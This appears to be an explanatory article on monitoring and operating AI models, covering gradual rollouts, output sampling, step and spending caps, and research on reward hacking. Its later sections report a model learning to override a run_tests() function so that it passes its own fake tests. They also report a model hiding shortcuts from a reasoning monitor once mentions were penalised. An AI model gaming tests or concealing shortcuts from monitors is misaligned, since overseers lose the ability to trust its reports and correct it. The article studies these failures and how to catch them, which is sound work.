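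A gradual release tests a change in real use before everyone gets it. The operator gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days. Both groups experience the same outages, busy periods and changes elsewhere in the product, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. If the operator is testing several changes, each needs its own random sample.

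Operators also have to compare particular kinds of session separately. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug raises the failure rate in those from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises from 10% to 11%, which an operator could easily dismiss. A team that shortens the history of idle sessions should therefore track resumed sessions on their own from the start.

The trial must be long enough to distinguish a real change in the complaint rate from chance. If one session in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint and a change doubles that rate, 2,000 sessions will produce about four complaints instead of two, which could easily be chance. In 50,000 sessions, there would be about 100 instead of 50.

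### Reading samples

Reading outputs can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, such as the methods missing from a compressed model's code. But a small sample can miss them. If 3% of responses have a fault, there is about a 5% chance that a random sample of 100 contains none. Operators are more likely to find faults if they also read the longest and shortest responses, those that reached a limit, and those from the kinds of session that a recent change affects.

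OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to test how well one model could detect properties such as reward hacking or reliance on a hint in another. In almost every setting, the monitoring model did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. It also did better when the reasoning was longer. There were exceptions, including a test of excessive deference to the user in which detection was poor even with the reasoning available.

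Lowering a model's effort to save tokens can therefore also make its behaviour harder to check. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort can come close to the capability of a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor, although it needs more computing power. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may have affected this comparison. It also found that asking follow-up questions about an answer helped with monitoring, especially at low effort. An operator could ask these questions only about suspicious responses instead of paying for longer reasoning every time.

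### Capping steps and spending

Because loop detectors miss some loops, an agent also needs limits on its total steps and total spending. A limit on each response is not enough. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a response that loops for 30,000 tokens costs $1.20. If the surrounding program treats the missing answer as a temporary error and retries 100 times with the same result, the retries cost $120, not counting input.

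A limit that is too low can also cause failures. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Reasoning hit max reasoning limit no response returned via API/Codex*, a user described models that reasoned until they reached a limit and never gave an answer. The reply pointed to a setting that caps the output tokens of each API call. With reasoning models, that cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a cap chosen to keep answers short can leave no room for an answer.

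Operators should record a response that hits a limit as unfinished. If they count it as an ordinary short answer, a growing number of failures may look like progress towards brevity. Recording these responses separately also lets operators check which were looping and which needed more tokens to complete useful work, since a higher limit would help only the second group.

### Collecting reports from users

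Anthropic did not initially reproduce the faults in Claude Code through its own use of the tool or its evaluations. Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix them by using the /feedback command and posting specific, reproducible examples online.

A general complaint that a tool has got worse is hard for engineers to investigate. In the Cursor thread, the person who replied asked for the request ID, a code that would let the team trace what happened on its servers. A reporting tool can attach this ID automatically, along with the software version, model, effort setting and time since the session was last active. For the caching bug, that last detail might have shown that complaints were concentrated in resumed sessions.

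### Catching reward hacking during training

All these checks come after training, when a model may already have learned to exploit its reward. *Steering RL Training* describes a benchmark for interventions during training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode off, on medium and hard Leetcode programming problems. They ran each set-up three times, for 200 steps with 16 answers per problem.

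The environment contained a deliberate flaw. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention the flaw. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, the model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it hacked in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. A model trained without the flaw in its environment almost never hacked.

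The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected hacks during training, and tried two ways of using it. With a penalty, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earns. With screening, the program left flagged answers out of the update to the weights. They compared several monitors:

- a perfect one, which used the real tests
- the same monitor with some of its verdicts reversed, to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%
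- a linear classifier that read the model's activations
- a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that judged the code

With the perfect monitor, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Both models also became better at programming than the one trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. Hacking may have risen slightly under screening because a correct answer that also replaced the tests didn't count as a hack, so training continued to reward replacing them.

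The imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. Although the activation classifier was about 80% accurate during training, no run with its penalty learned to hack, but one run with screening did. With the penalty based on the 90% accurate monitor, hacking averaged 15% because one of the three runs failed.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a penalty of this size can fail. Let a passing solution earn 1 and a flagged answer lose 1, and let s be the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. A monitor that is right 90% of the time catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, so:

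average reward for hacking = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

average reward for honest attempts = s − 0.1

Hacking earns more than honest attempts whenever the model can solve fewer than 20% of the problems. Doubling the penalty changes the averages to −0.8 for hacking and s − 0.2 for honest attempts, where s is the success rate, so honest attempts then earn more at any success rate. This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results, because it predicts worse ones at 70% accuracy, where hacking would earn more unless the model could solve at least 60% of the problems. Hacking exceeded 20% in only one penalty run in the benchmark, apparently the failed run at 90% accuracy. In the other runs, the model may never have hacked often enough for the behaviour to become established.

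As a monitor during training, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. The penalty based on its judgments still gave some protection, whereas the model learned to hack in two of three screening runs. Both methods made the model noticeably worse at learning to program, because Haiku flagged so many honest answers. Across all the monitors, the model tended to program better when the monitor was more accurate. At equal accuracy, screening reduced programming ability slightly less than the penalty did, but hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs.

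The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which a prompt encourages or permits hacking during training and the developer removes it afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate hacking with the prompt and not hack without it. The results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that gave the most protection also reduced programming ability the most.

The benchmark ran each set-up three times, so one unusual run can change the ranking of two methods. This makes it better evidence that monitoring helps than that any particular method is best. It also used a hack, replacing a test function, that the real tests could identify exactly. A developer training for brevity would need a monitor that recognises missing work, which is harder to define.

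### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Lowering the reward whenever a model's monitored reasoning mentions a shortcut can hide shortcuts without ending them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

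Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the finding in Google's safety report that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased.

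Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The result is limited because the run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who finds a shortcut in the reasoning can instead repair the task or test that rewarded it.
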